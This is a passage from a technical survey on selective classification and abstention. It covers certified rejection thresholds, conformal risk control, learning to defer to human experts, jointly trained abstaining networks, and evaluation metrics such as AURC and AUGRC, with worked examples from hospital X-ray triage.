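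A risk target is harder to meet reliably. Zhou and Wang (2026), in *False Sense of Safety in Selective Signal Classification*, tested the obvious method, which is to choose the threshold that accepts the most cases while keeping the observed error rate within the target. With 200 simulated calibration cases and a target of 5%, the error rate on new cases exceeded the target in 49% to 73% of trials. An observed error rate can fall below the true rate by chance, and a search over many thresholds tends to pick one where this has happened.

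The diatom study, *On the Benefits of Uncertainty Estimation for Species Classification*, aims for a high-probability limit on selective risk but sets its threshold, 0.934, by a simpler method. At that threshold the system accepted 66.2% of the test specimens and did very well on them, but this test result does not establish the limit. The study also argues that the threshold is trustworthy only if the probabilities are well calibrated. That is true of a threshold set to 1 − d, but one chosen by counting errors among accepted specimens needs only a good ranking.

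Geifman and El-Yaniv replace the observed error rate with an upper limit on the true one. Their procedure, Selection with Guaranteed Risk, starts from m labelled examples, a target risk r\* and a tolerated failure probability δ:

1. Sort the examples by confidence.
2. Take the score of the middle example as a trial threshold, and accept every example that scores at least as high.
3. Count the accepted examples, n, and the errors among them, k. Find the error rate b at which k or fewer errors would have probability δ′:

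   Σⱼ₌₀ᵏ C(n, j) · bʲ · (1 − b)ⁿ⁻ʲ = δ′.

4. If b is below r\*, try a lower threshold to accept more. Otherwise try a higher one. Each step halves the range that is left.
5. After ⌈log₂ m⌉ steps, return the last threshold and its limit b.

Step 3 is the Clopper–Pearson limit, which comes directly from the binomial distribution. Suppose the hospital fixes a threshold in advance and 10 of 1,000 accepted labels are wrong, an observed error rate of 1.0%. With δ′ = 0.05, the upper limit is about 1.7%, because a true error rate of 1.7% would produce 10 or fewer errors only about one time in twenty.

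Each threshold the procedure tries is another chance of a misleading result, so Geifman and El-Yaniv set δ′ to δ divided by the number of steps. If the 1,000 accepted labels come from 1,250 calibration images, there are 11 steps, and the limit for the same 10 errors rises to about 2.1%. With a target of 2%, the threshold would have passed if the hospital had fixed it in advance, but it fails because it was chosen by searching.

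Even this correction looks too small. The proof sketch treats the threshold at each step as fixed, but the procedure chooses each new threshold based on the errors it has already counted. Although it tries only 11 thresholds, it could have ended up at almost any of the 1,250. Correcting for all 1,250 would put the limit at about 2.9%.

The published limits for CIFAR-10 are also tighter than the formula allows. For the 1% target, the calibration figures correspond to 31 errors among 3,911 accepted images, with δ = 0.001. The formula then gives a limit of about 1.5%, or 1.3% without correcting for the search, but the paper reports 0.99%. The threshold did well on the test images, but those counts don't support the stated 99.9% confidence in a 1% limit. The procedure is still in use. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) applies it to identifying molecules from mass spectra.

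The returned limit b can also be above the target r\*. If the confidence score is poor, there may be no threshold that meets the target, but the procedure still returns the last threshold it tried. The user has to compare b with r\* before relying on the result.

### Safer ways to search

In *Learn then Test*, Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021) test, for each candidate threshold, the hypothesis that its risk is above the target. They keep the thresholds for which they can reject this hypothesis after a standard correction for testing many hypotheses at once. With probability at least 1 − δ, every threshold they keep has a true risk within the target, so the user may pick any of them, such as the one with the highest coverage on the data used for the tests.

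The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides δ by the number of candidates on a grid fixed in advance. *ShiftGuard* uses it for 315 combinations of score, threshold and sample size on CIFAR-10, so each test runs at a significance level of 0.05/315, or about 0.00016. With 1,000 calibration images and a target error rate of 5%, the system using the best score accepted 84.8% of the test images and misclassified 2.05% of them. The error rate is well below the target because certifying a threshold from a small sample requires a safety margin, which makes the system reject some images it could have labelled while still meeting the target. With 250 calibration images, the method could not certify any threshold at the 5% target for two of the five scores.

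Fixed-sequence testing is often less conservative. The user orders the thresholds beforehand, usually from strict to lenient, tests each at the full δ, and stops at the first failure. The procedure can certify a bad threshold only if the first bad one in the order passes its test, which happens with probability at most δ. This bound doesn't depend on the number of candidates, so a finer grid doesn't lower the confidence level. *CascadeFilter* (2026) uses this method to search over two thresholds jointly, correcting only for the number of separate sequences.

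The sequence is vulnerable at its first step because the strictest threshold may select no cases. The upper limit on the error rate is then 100%, and the sequence fails. In *Certified AI Triage of ICU Alarms* (2026), which concerns suppressing alarms in intensive care, the strictest threshold selected no alarms in 15 of 18 runs. An earlier version of the system certified nothing in 45 attempts for this reason.

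Even a perfect record needs some length. By a formula that Zhou and Wang give, an error-free set of accepted cases meets a target r\* only if it contains at least

ln(1/δ′) / ln(1/(1 − r\*))

cases. For a 5% target and δ′ = 0.05, that is 59. A hospital could sensibly begin its sequence at a threshold that accepts more than that. With a Bonferroni correction over 200 thresholds and δ = 0.1, the requirement rises to 149. The looser Hoeffding inequality, a common substitute for the binomial limit, would need 1,520.

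### What conformal guarantees promise

The guarantees above apply to the threshold the hospital ends up with. With probability 1 − δ over the draw of the calibration images, that threshold's true selective risk is within the target. Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 builds on conformal prediction, which usually guarantees only that the error rate stays within the target on average over many repetitions, each with new calibration images and new patients. A hospital that calibrates once may therefore still get a threshold that is too lenient, but it gains coverage because it no longer has to guard against an unlucky calibration sample. The usual assumption is exchangeability, which means that every ordering of the calibration and new images is equally likely.

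The usual conformal proof requires a loss that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes. Selective risk can move either way, because accepting one more correct label lowers it and accepting one more wrong label raises it. The standard trick is to count 1 − r\* for each accepted error, −r\* for each accepted correct label and 0 for each rejection. The expected total is at most zero exactly when the selective risk is at most r\*. But this total can also rise or fall as the threshold moves, so it doesn't meet the proof's requirement either.

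*Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (Angelopoulos, 2026) shows that how far the risk exceeds its target depends on how much the chosen threshold moves when one example is removed from the calibration data. On ImageNet, with 1,000 calibration images and a target accuracy of 90%, the estimated excess was 0.006. The uncorrected method's accuracy was just below 90%, and *Learn then Test* was much more cautious.

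*LEC* (2025) uses the same trick to get less conservative thresholds than methods based on upper confidence limits. Its rule takes the most lenient threshold that satisfies the constraint on the calibration data. In *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models*, Wang, Ye and colleagues (2026) construct a case with independent draws in which LEC's rule misses the target. They also point out that an excess in the total must be divided by the acceptance rate to give the excess in the error rate, so at 50% coverage an excess of 0.006 becomes 0.012. Angelopoulos's stated bound for selective accuracy omits this division.

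Wang and colleagues fix the method by starting from a threshold already known to be safe and allowing only a short search beyond it. The safe threshold has a reserve equal to its coverage times the gap between r\* and its error rate, and the search may use up no more than this reserve. If group A is the safe starting point, with 50% coverage, 2% errors and a target r\* of 5%, the reserve is 0.5 × 0.03 = 0.015. With 1,000 calibration images, their more generous condition then lets the threshold move past at most 14 further images. The ideal rule would add all of group B, which is 30% of the images, so the guarantee is sound but leads the classifier to reject many images that the ideal rule would accept.

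*Conformal Selective Prediction with General Risk Control* gives two guarantees under exchangeability. The first limits the expected loss from accepted inputs as a share of all inputs, and the second limits the average loss per accepted input in a batch. For groups A and B, these figures are 4% and 5%. The paper recommends the first when the total number of errors must stay within a fixed limit, and the second when every issued label should come from a low-risk set. *Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2025) lets the system answer with a set of possible labels, and calibrates the set size and rejection threshold together.

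These limits on risk don't limit the cost of abstaining. A system that withholds 98% of its labels can meet any of them and still leave the radiologists with nearly all the work. *A Joint Finite-Sample Certificate for Adaptive Selective Conformal Risk Control* (2026) comes closer to what is required for Chow's problem, because it bounds the selected risk, the acceptance probability and the overall utility at once, with probability 1 − δ.

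### What breaks the guarantees

The guarantee of ordinary conformal prediction doesn't carry over to the inputs a system chooses to label. The method gives each input a set of labels that contains the true one, say, 90% of the time. With two classes, a system might issue a label only when the set contains just one. A set with both labels is never wrong, so all the errors fall on the issued labels. If half the sets have one label, the error rate among them is 20%. Humbert, Gazin and colleagues (2025), in *Online selective conformal inference*, avoid this by adjusting the threshold only after accepted cases. Their limit on the long-run error share among accepted cases holds for any sequence of inputs, even one that changes over time, provided someone reveals the true label after each decision. This is practical for next-day forecasts, but in the hospital someone would have to read the images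 that the system was supposed to handle.

Changing the target after seeing the result can also void a guarantee. *Everywhere Valid Bounds on False Discovery Proportions in Conformal Inference* (2026) describes a scientist who tests 100 hypotheses at an error level of 5%, makes only two discoveries, and relaxes the level to 10%. The guarantee no longer holds, because it required the level to be fixed beforehand. *ShiftGuard* avoids this problem because its limits hold for all candidate thresholds at once and don't depend on the target.

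The binomial limit assumes that cases are independent. In *Risk-Controlled Selective LLM Answering by Pricing Label-Free Checks* (2026), the data average 4.74 answers per problem, and errors on answers to the same problem have a correlation of 0.45. By the usual formula for clustered samples, 1,000 such answers carry about as much information as 370 independent ones. Several X-rays of the same patient would also violate the independence assumption.

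Thresholds fail most seriously when the population changes after calibration. Zhou and Wang calibrated thresholds on some simulated groups of cases and applied them to others. At δ = 0.1, the certified methods should exceed the target in at most 10% of trials. They exceeded it in at most 1% of trials when calibration and test cases came from the same mix of groups, but in 9% to 30% when the groups were different. In a test on detecting AI-generated images, the result depended on which image generators were missing from the calibration data. With a target of 20%, the threshold never failed when the new data included at most one of the three hardest generators, and always failed when they included all three.

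Calibrating separately on each group and using the strictest threshold fixed most of this, but in the simulation it cut coverage from 62% to 2% at a target of 10%. Calibrating only on hard cases can also lose too much coverage. In *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), a threshold calibrated on hard examples rejected every easy one, although a threshold calibrated on easy examples accepted all the easy examples with a risk of 0.8%.

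If the hospital knows how its patients have changed, it can give more weight to calibration images that resemble the new ones. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends its guarantee to this case by weighting each image by the ratio of its density in the new population to its density in the old one. When some weights are large, a few images determine the result, so the hospital needs more calibration images. It usually has to estimate the weights, and the paper leaves a finite-sample guarantee that covers the estimation errors as an open problem.

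## Unequal costs and jointly trained classifiers: where the two rankings part

Every threshold so far has been applied to the same ranking of inputs by error probability. Rejection requires a different ranking when some errors are worse than others, or when rejecting some inputs is worse than rejecting others. While a classifier is still being trained, its errors change, so there is no fixed set of them to rank.

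### Errors with different prices

Suppose that every wrong label in group B is a missed pneumonia, which costs 10, and that every other wrong label costs 1. The conditional risk is then

r(x) = e(x) · m(x),

where m(x) is the average cost of a wrong label on x.

| Group | Images | e(x) | m(x) | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0.02 | 1 | 0.02 |
| B | 30 | 0.10 | 10 | 1.00 |
| C | 15 | 0.40 | 1 | 0.40 |
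| D | 5 | 0.60 | 1 | 0.60 |

A detector still flags D first, then C, then B. A rejector should now withhold B first, then D, then C. If the hospital wants 70% coverage, the two rankings give these results per 100 images:

| Ranking | Rejected | Wrong labels issued | Selective risk | Missed-error rate | False rejection rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| by r(x) | B | 10 | 0.14 | 77% | 31% |
| by e(x) | C, D and a third of B | 3 | 0.30 | 23% | 23% |

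Ranking by r(x) halves the loss but more than triples the number of wrong labels issued. It is a very poor error detector, with 27 false alarms for 3 errors caught.

Smaller differences in cost may not change the ranking. Labels in group C are wrong four times as often as those in group B, so an error in B has to cost more than four times as much before the rejector rejects inputs in B before those in C. At a cost of 3, r(x) in group B would be 0.30, and the two tasks would again rank inputs in the same order.

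Weighting each missed error by its loss does not restore the equivalence. By the general theorem of Průša and Franc, such a detector ranks inputs by r(x)/(1 − e(x)), the loss per correct label let through. The ratio is 1.11 in group B and 1.50 in group D, so the detector flags D before B, while the rejector withholds B before D. The orders differ because the detector is penalized only for false alarms, and group D has few correct labels to flag by mistake, whereas the rejector is penalized for every label it withholds. When all errors have the same loss, r(x)/(1 − e(x)) rises with r(x) and the two rankings agree, but when losses differ, the ratio need not rise with r(x).

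The two rankings can also differ when the table of costs is the same for every image. For example, a classifier might label images "pneumonia" or "normal", with a cost of 10 for a missed pneumonia and 1 for a false alarm. If an image shows pneumonia with probability p, the label "normal" has an expected loss of 10p and the label "pneumonia" has an expected loss of 1 − p, so the Bayes classifier predicts "pneumonia" whenever p is above 1/11.

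| p | Label | e(x) | r(x) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | normal | 0.05 | 0.50 |
| 0.20 | pneumonia | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 0.60 | pneumonia | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The rejector withholds the first row's label before the third row's, although the first is only one-eighth as likely to be wrong. A detector would correctly mark the second row's label as probably wrong, but changing that label to "normal" would raise the expected loss from 0.80 to 2.00.

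### When the person who takes over can be wrong

Chow's rule charges a fixed cost d for every rejection. In a hospital that sends rejected images to a radiologist, the cost depends on the image, because the radiologist may also misread it. Let d(x) be the expected cost of rejecting x. The best rule accepts x when r(x) < d(x) and rejects it when r(x) > d(x). Suppose every error costs 1, the radiologist errs on x with probability h(x), and each reading costs a fee c. Then r(x) = e(x) and d(x) = h(x) + c, so the hospital should refer an image only when the radiologist's error probability is lower than the network's by more than the fee, or e(x) − h(x) > c.

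Suppose a reading costs 0.05 and blur hides the disease from the radiologist as much as from the network:

| Group | Network's error e(x) | Radiologist's error h(x) | Cost of referral | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.06 | issue the label |
| B | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.07 | refer |
| C | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.45 | issue the label |
| D | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.65 | issue the label |

Referring only group B gives the lowest average cost, 0.121 per image. No threshold on e(x) can select B without also selecting C and D. The best threshold refers no images, at an average cost of 0.130, so a perfect error detector would be useless for triage here.

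A limit on the radiologist's working hours changes the ranking again. If an image takes t(x) minutes to read, the hospital gains most by referring images in decreasing order of (r(x) − h(x))/t(x), the loss avoided per minute. Suppose the radiologist never errs and every error has a loss of 1. Referring a group D image that takes 20 minutes then avoids 0.03 errors per minute, while referring a group B image that takes one minute avoids 0.10, so the group B image should go first.

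### Learning to defer

Learning to defer means training a system to decide, for each input, whether to answer or pass it to an expert. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, count the classifier's errors on the inputs it keeps and the expert's errors on the rest. They prove that the best system defers when the expert is at least as likely to be right as the most probable class, and otherwise labels x with that class. This is the rule above with no fee, though they note that a fee c(x) fits easily into the analysis. The expert may know things the classifier doesn't, such as a patient's history, but the system has to decide without them, so the rule uses the expert's chance of being right given x alone.

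Neither probability is known, so the system has to learn the rule from examples that include both the true label and the expert's answer. The number of errors changes in jumps, so gradient descent can't minimise it directly. The usual remedy is to minimise a smooth function instead, called a surrogate loss. A surrogate is consistent if minimising it over all possible functions leads to the same decisions as minimising the number of errors. Earlier work had a consistent surrogate for two classes, but finding one for more classes was an open problem.

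Mozannar and Sontag solved it by adding one output to the network, for deferral. With softmax outputs p₁ to p_K for the classes and p_defer for the extra output, the loss on an example with true label y is

−log p_y − [expert is right] · log p_defer,

where the bracket is 1 if the expert answered correctly and 0 otherwise. If q(x) is the probability that the expert is right, the loss is lowest when

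pₖ = P(y = k | x) / (1 + q(x)) and p_defer = q(x) / (1 + q(x)).

All outputs have the same denominator, so the deferral output is largest exactly when q(x) exceeds every class probability. Suppose an image has class probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10, and the radiologist is right on such images 80% of the time. The ideal outputs are 0.33, 0.17 and 0.06 for the classes and 0.44 for deferral, so the system defers.

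An alternative is to train a classifier and a separate model of the expert, then defer to the expert when the expert model is more confident than the classifier. With unlimited data and unrestricted models, this also finds the best deferral rule. But with 2,000 training images from CIFAR-10 and a simulated expert who knew five of the ten classes, Mozannar and Sontag's system was right 70.1% of the time and the two-model system 62.3%.

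A further experiment used a simulated annotator whose answers were drawn from those of real people and were right on 95.2% of CIFAR-10 images. The joint system reached 96.3% accuracy and answered 52% of the images itself, while the two-model system reached 95.1%, no better than the annotator alone, and answered 79%. This comparison ignores the cost of referrals, which favours the joint system because it makes more of them. If each referral had cost more than about 4% of the cost of an error, the two-model system as trained would have had the lower total cost.

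Sending each case to the more reliable party can also distribute errors unevenly across groups. In a test on screening tweets for hate speech and offensive language, Mozannar and Sontag measured how much more often tweets in African-American English were wrongly flagged than other tweets. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for a simulated expert with the same accuracy on both groups, but 0.449 for the two-model system that combined them.

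Later work generalises the method. *Sample Efficient Learning of Predictors that Complement Humans* (2022) shows how to turn any consistent loss for ordinary classification into one for deferral. *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice* (2026) covers a choice among several experts, each with a fee. The optimal router picks the expert with the lowest expected loss plus fee, and the paper proves that the standard type of surrogate recovers this choice. When the experts are the network and the radiologist, this rule compares r(x) with d(x). All these methods need the experts' answers or costs for training, and labels from radiologists cost money. *Budgeted Multiple-Expert Deferral* (2025) therefore has the training procedure choose which expert costs to query, within a budget.

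### When the classifier should adapt to its rejector

If a learner can choose any classifier, adding a rejector doesn't change which labels are best. An accepted input adds to the loss only through its own label, so the best label for x is the one with the lowest expected loss, whatever happens to other inputs. Franc and colleagues prove that, in both the bounded-improvement and the bounded-abstention model, an optimal solution stays optimal when its classifier is replaced with the Bayes classifier. The labels on rejected inputs can be anything, since nobody uses them. In that case, the hospital could train the classifier first and add the rejector afterwards without making the result worse.

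Real learners choose from a restricted class of classifiers. Suppose the class contains only two:

- F is wrong on 20% of every kind of input.
- G is always right on an identifiable 70% of inputs and always wrong on the other 30%.

Without rejection, F is the better classifier, with 80% accuracy against G's 70%. But e(x) is 0.20 everywhere for F, so rejection cannot help it, and its selective risk is 20% at every coverage. G can reject the 30% of inputs it gets wrong, which gives it a selective risk of zero at 70% coverage. At a higher coverage κ, its risk is (κ − 0.70)/κ, which reaches 20% at 87.5% coverage. The hospital should prefer G below that coverage and F above it. With a fixed reject cost d, the expected cost is 0.3d for G and the smaller of 0.2 and d for F, so G has the lower expected cost whenever d is below 2/3.

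Someone who trains the classifier for accuracy and adds a rejector later would end up with F. An unrestricted learner would not have to choose between F and G, because it could use G's labels on the 70% and F's on the rest, for an overall error rate of 6%. A detection score is perfect for G and no better than chance for F, so it ranks G above F even at full coverage, where F is the better choice.

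Mozannar and Sontag give a similar case in which both the classifier and the rejector must be linear. The data have two groups, and the expert handles the larger one perfectly. A linear classifier trained on all the data may fit neither group, but one trained only on the smaller group does well on the inputs it will keep. In 200 random problems, their method was on average 6.4 percentage points more accurate than separate training. This gain required a modified loss that doesn't reward the classifier for fitting examples the expert gets right. With the original, consistent loss, the method only matched separate training.

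Consistency is a property of the minimum over all functions, so it guarantees little when the hypothesis class is small. Realizable consistency applies when some classifier and rejector in the class together make no errors. It requires that minimising the surrogate loss then brings the error to zero. *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) develops losses with both properties.

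### Training a deep network to abstain

Deep networks can represent very complicated functions, but their capacity and training data are finite, so in principle they too could gain from ignoring inputs they will reject. In *SelectiveNet*, Geifman and El-Yaniv (2019) compare this to an exam with ten questions, one per topic, of which students must answer five. A student who prepares only the five easiest topics may well score higher than one who studies all ten.

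SelectiveNet is a network with a shared body and three sets of output layers, called heads. One head predicts the class, another gives a selection score g(x) between 0 and 1, and a third also predicts the class but serves only for training. For a target coverage κ, the first two heads minimise

Σ g(x) · loss(x) / Σ g(x) + λ · max(0, κ − average g)².

The first term is a selective risk that weights each training example by its selection score. The second penalises coverage below the target. The third head has an ordinary loss on all examples, which makes up half of the total loss. Without it, the network would concentrate on a fraction κ of the examples before it had learned useful features, and might settle on the wrong examples. After training, a threshold on g(x) is chosen using unlabelled images so that coverage meets the target.

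Because g(x) varies continuously, SelectiveNet gives examples different weights during training but accepts or rejects them outright in use. *Gumbel-Softmax Selective Networks* (2022) removes this mismatch by allowing yes-or-no selection during training in a way that still works with gradient descent.

Deep Gamblers, by Liu, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Gamblers*, needs only one extra output. The network acts like a gambler who splits a stake among the classes and may hold some in reserve. A bet on the true class pays o times the amount, other bets are lost, and the reserve comes back unchanged. The loss is

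−log(o · p_y + p_reserve).

The payoff o must be between 1 and the number of classes. Below 1, the best strategy is to bet nothing, and above the number of classes, it is to bet everything.

Suppose that o = 2 and the gambler bets a share b on the most probable class, which has probability p. A win leaves 1 + b and a loss leaves 1 − b. The average logarithm, p · log(1 + b) + (1 − p) · log(1 − b), is highest at b = 2p − 1 when p is above 1/2, so the ideal reserve is 2(1 − p), twice the error probability. If p is 1/2 or less, the gambler reserves everything. The ideal reserve therefore ranks inputs in the same order as e(x), except that it ties those with e(x) of at least 1/2, and it has no advantage over an ideal maximum softmax probability (MSP). Liu and colleagues point out that one can compute the best rejection score from the class probabilities without training for it. They consider the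 method's core to be the better internal representation the network learns.

Huang, Zhang and Zhang (2020), in *Self-Adaptive Training*, also add an output for abstaining, but use the network's own past predictions to decide which examples are hard. Each training example has a target t for its given label, which starts at 1. After an initial period, every pass through the data moves t a little towards the probability that the network currently gives that label. The loss is

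−t · log p_y − (1 − t) · log p_abstain.

If the network keeps giving the label a high probability, t stays near 1 and the loss is close to the ordinary one. If that probability stays low, t falls and the loss pushes the network towards abstaining.

On CIFAR-10, Huang and colleagues compare error rates on the accepted images, taking the figures for the older methods from the original papers:

| Coverage | Ordinary training, MSP | SelectiveNet | Deep Gamblers | Self-adaptive training |
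|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 6.79% | 6.79% | 6.12% | 6.05% |
| 90% | 2.89% | 2.43% | 2.19% | 1.93% |
| 80% | 1.05% | 0.86% | 0.66% | 0.67% |
| 70% | 0.42% | 0.32% | 0.43% | 0.34% |

At 70% coverage, SelectiveNet makes only about 7 fewer errors than ordinary training among 7,000 accepted test images, although the gains look large in relative terms. Deep Gamblers has no gain at this coverage.

There is some evidence that SelectiveNet does what the exam analogy suggests. In Geifman and El-Yaniv's plots of the networks' internal representations, SelectiveNet separated the classes well among the images it accepted but poorly among those it rejected, while an ordinary network separated them fairly well in both groups. They suggest that SelectiveNet doesn't waste capacity on images it will reject. But training for the exact coverage seems to matter less than this explanation implies. A network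 trained for 90% coverage had an error rate of 0.79% when they set its threshold for 80%, against 0.86% for the network trained for 80%. It did worse only much further from its target, with 0.51% against 0.32% at 70% coverage.

### Which score to use after joint training

These comparisons change the network and the confidence score at the same time. Rabanser and Papernot separate the score's ranking error from approximation error, which comes from a classifier that makes more mistakes than necessary. Joint training could reduce either. Deep Gamblers and self-adaptive training both make fewer errors than ordinary training at full coverage, where the ranking has no effect, so at least part of their advantage comes from the classifier.

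After training, the network is a fixed classifier again, so if all errors cost the same, its own e(x) is again the best ranking for both detection and rejection. The output trained for rejection is only one possible estimate of e(x). In 2022 Feng and colleagues proposed training the network with one of these methods, then discarding its rejection output and using its MSP instead.

Mishra, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Selective Prior Synchronization via SYNC Loss*, repeated this comparison on harder data, including CIFAR-100 and ImageNet-100, a set of larger photographs in a hundred classes. They also tested their own method, SYNC. Each cell below gives the error rate on accepted images, first with the method's own rejection score and then with the MSP:

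| Data and method | 70% coverage | 50% coverage | 10% coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, SelectiveNet | 12.1% / 8.9% | 10.4% / 4.2% | 9.0% / 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, Deep Gamblers | 16.1% / 9.0% | 13.5% / 4.4% | 9.5% / 1.1% |
| CIFAR-100, SYNC | 9.3% / 8.1% | 4.0% / 3.5% | 0.4% / 0.7% |
| ImageNet-100, SelectiveNet | 8.3% / 8.5% | 5.5% / 4.5% | 4.0% / 0.2% |
| ImageNet-100, Deep Gamblers | 18.9% / 9.6% | 18.9% / 6.2% | 17.5% / 2.0% |
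| ImageNet-100, SYNC | 7.3% / 9.0% | 3.3% / 5.6% | 0.9% / 0.8% |

For the two older methods, the MSP is usually far better than the method's own score. The reserve in Deep Gamblers barely separates correct predictions from errors on ImageNet-100. Accepting only the tenth of images that it ranks best lowers the error rate from 20.8% to 17.5%. The exceptions are with SelectiveNet, whose own score is slightly better than the MSP at 70% coverage on ImageNet-100 and about equal to it on Stanford Cars, a set of photographs of car models.

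Mishra and colleagues attribute SelectiveNet's weak score to how it is trained. The selection head learns from which training examples have a high loss, but a large network eventually fits nearly all its training examples. The head then has few mistakes to learn from, so it gives high scores to kinds of images that the network will misclassify in use.

SYNC adds a term to SelectiveNet's loss that pulls the two scores together during training:

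μ · (g(x) − MSP(x)^γ)²,

where μ sets the weight of the term and γ the shape of the target. The selection head gets a signal even for examples that the network already labels correctly, since those can still differ in MSP. On ImageNet-100, the resulting score beats the MSP of the same network at every coverage from 20% to 90%. It also beats the MSP of SelectiveNet at 30% coverage and above, though not at 10% or 20%. A learned rejection score can therefore outperform the MSP, even when the MSP was part of its training target.

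On CIFAR-100, the MSP remains better at most coverages. The figures in the table come from networks trained with different values of γ, 0.5 for SYNC's own score and 2.5 for the MSP. With γ = 1 for both, the error rate at 70% coverage is 10.0% with SYNC's own score and 8.6% with the MSP.

At partial coverage, the main comparisons don't include an ordinarily trained network whose inputs are ranked by MSP, so they cannot separate the benefit of joint training from the benefit of a good score. At full coverage, SYNC lowers the error rate from 21.8% to 20.2% on ImageNet-100 and from 22.3% to 21.2% on CIFAR-100. A change in the ranking alone could not lower these rates, because no inputs are rejected at full coverage.

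## Why the usual metrics can disagree

The best training method can depend on the coverage used for the comparison, as the CIFAR-10 error rates showed. Researchers usually want one number per system, so they average performance over all thresholds. For a fixed classifier, the common averages agree when one score is at least as good as another at every threshold. When the curves cross or the classifiers differ, these averages can rank two systems in opposite orders.

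### Four metrics on ten predictions

Suppose a network labels ten X-rays, and score S ranks the labels from most to least confident. The labels at ranks 2, 9 and 10 are wrong, so the accuracy, acc, is 0.7. The hospital accepts labels from the top of the list down:

| Labels accepted | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last label accepted | right | wrong | right | right | right | right | right | right | wrong | wrong |
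| Selective risk | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.30 |
| Accepted errors / all ten | 0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |

Failure AUROC is the probability that a randomly drawn correct prediction has a higher confidence score than a randomly drawn wrong one, with ties counted as one half. Seven correct and three wrong predictions make 21 pairs of one correct and one wrong prediction. One correct prediction ranks above the error at rank 2, and all seven rank above each of the other two errors, so failure AUROC is 15/21, or 0.714.

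AURC is the area under the curve of selective risk against coverage, and lower is better. On a finite list it is usually the average of the selective risks, which is 0.224 here.

Excess AURC is meant to remove the effect of accuracy. It subtracts the AURC that the same predictions would have if every error were at the bottom of the list. That ideal AURC is 0.065 here, which leaves an excess of 0.159. On a large test set, the ideal ranking has no errors up to a coverage of acc and a selective risk of (c − acc)/c at any higher coverage c. The area under this curve is

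(1 − acc) + acc · ln(acc).

The formula for excess AURC in Jaeger and colleagues' appendix omits the term 1 − acc, so it is not safe to copy.

Traub, Bungert and colleagues proposed AUGRC, the area under the curve of generalised risk against coverage, in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems* (2024). Generalised risk is the share of all inputs that are both accepted and misclassified, which Chow called the error rate. Joining the points in the last row with straight lines, starting from zero, gives an area of 0.105. AUGRC can't exceed 1/2, because generalised risk can't exceed coverage.

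### AUGRC from accuracy and failure AUROC

Draw two predictions at random from a large test set, and use the score of the first as the threshold. Every coverage between 0 and 1 is then equally likely, so AUGRC is the probability that the second prediction is wrong and scores higher than the first. This can happen in two ways:

- The first prediction is correct, the second is wrong, and the wrong one scores higher. The probability is acc · (1 − acc) · (1 − AUROC).
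- Both predictions are wrong, and the second scores higher. The probability is ½(1 − acc)², since either is equally likely to score higher.

Adding the two gives the identity that Traub and colleagues derive by integration:

AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) · acc · (1 − acc) + ½(1 − acc)².

For score S, this is 0.06 + 0.045, or 0.105 as before. Traub and colleagues also interpret AUGRC as the probability that, of two random predictions, either both are wrong or one is wrong and outscores the correct one. But that probability is twice the AUGRC, because the order of the two predictions doesn't matter.

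If accuracy is fixed, the second term is constant and the first falls linearly as failure AUROC rises, so AUGRC and failure AUROC rank the scores for one classifier in the same order. Across classifiers, AUGRC also depends on accuracy. When accuracy and failure AUROC are both 0.9, raising accuracy by one percentage point lowers AUGRC about as much as raising failure AUROC by two points.

That exchange rate comes from averaging over all coverages, not from anyone's actual costs. At coverage c and reject cost d, the abstention cost is the generalised risk plus d(1 − c), which averages to AUGRC + d/2 over all coverages. Since d/2 is the same for every system, AUGRC ranks systems by the expected abstention cost for a hospital that picks its coverage uniformly at random. A real hospital would try to pick the coverage with the lowest abstention cost.

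### Why AURC can give a different order

An error at rank k counts towards the selective risk at every later point in the list, so it adds

(1/n) · (1/k + 1/(k + 1) + … + 1/n)

to the AURC of n predictions. AURC is therefore a weighted error rate, as *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* (2024) shows in general. On a long list, an error that enters at coverage c has a weight of about −ln(c), compared with 1 − c for AUGRC. An error one hundredth of the way down counts 6.6 times as much as one halfway down in AURC, but only about twice as much in AUGRC.

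Compare score S with a second score for the same network, T, and with a score U for a less accurate network:

| Score | Ranks of the wrong labels | Accuracy | Failure AUROC | AURC | Excess AURC | AUGRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 2, 9, 10 | 0.7 | 0.714 | 0.224 | 0.159 | 0.105 |
| T | 5, 7, 8 | 0.7 | 0.667 | 0.166 | 0.101 | 0.115 |
| U | 5, 6, 7, 9 | 0.6 | 0.708 | 0.218 | 0.106 | 0.150 |

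S is better than T by failure AUROC and AUGRC but worse by AURC. U also has a better AURC than S, even though its accuracy and failure AUROC are lower. The error at rank 2 alone accounts for 86% of S's AURC.

Either order can be right, depending on the coverage. At 40% coverage, one in four accepted labels is wrong with S, and none are wrong with T or U. At 80% coverage, one in eight is wrong with S, and three in eight are wrong with T or U. A hospital that accepts only its most confident labels should choose T, and one that accepts most of them should choose S.

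For a fixed classifier, excess AURC subtracts the same number from the AURC of every confidence score, so it ranks the scores in the same order as AURC. When classifiers differ, it still depends on their accuracy. *What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) gives the example of two classifiers that assign the same confidence to every prediction, which makes their confidence scores equally useless for detecting errors. Yet excess AURC is about 0.32 for the classifier with 20% accuracy and 0.18 for the one with 80% accuracy.

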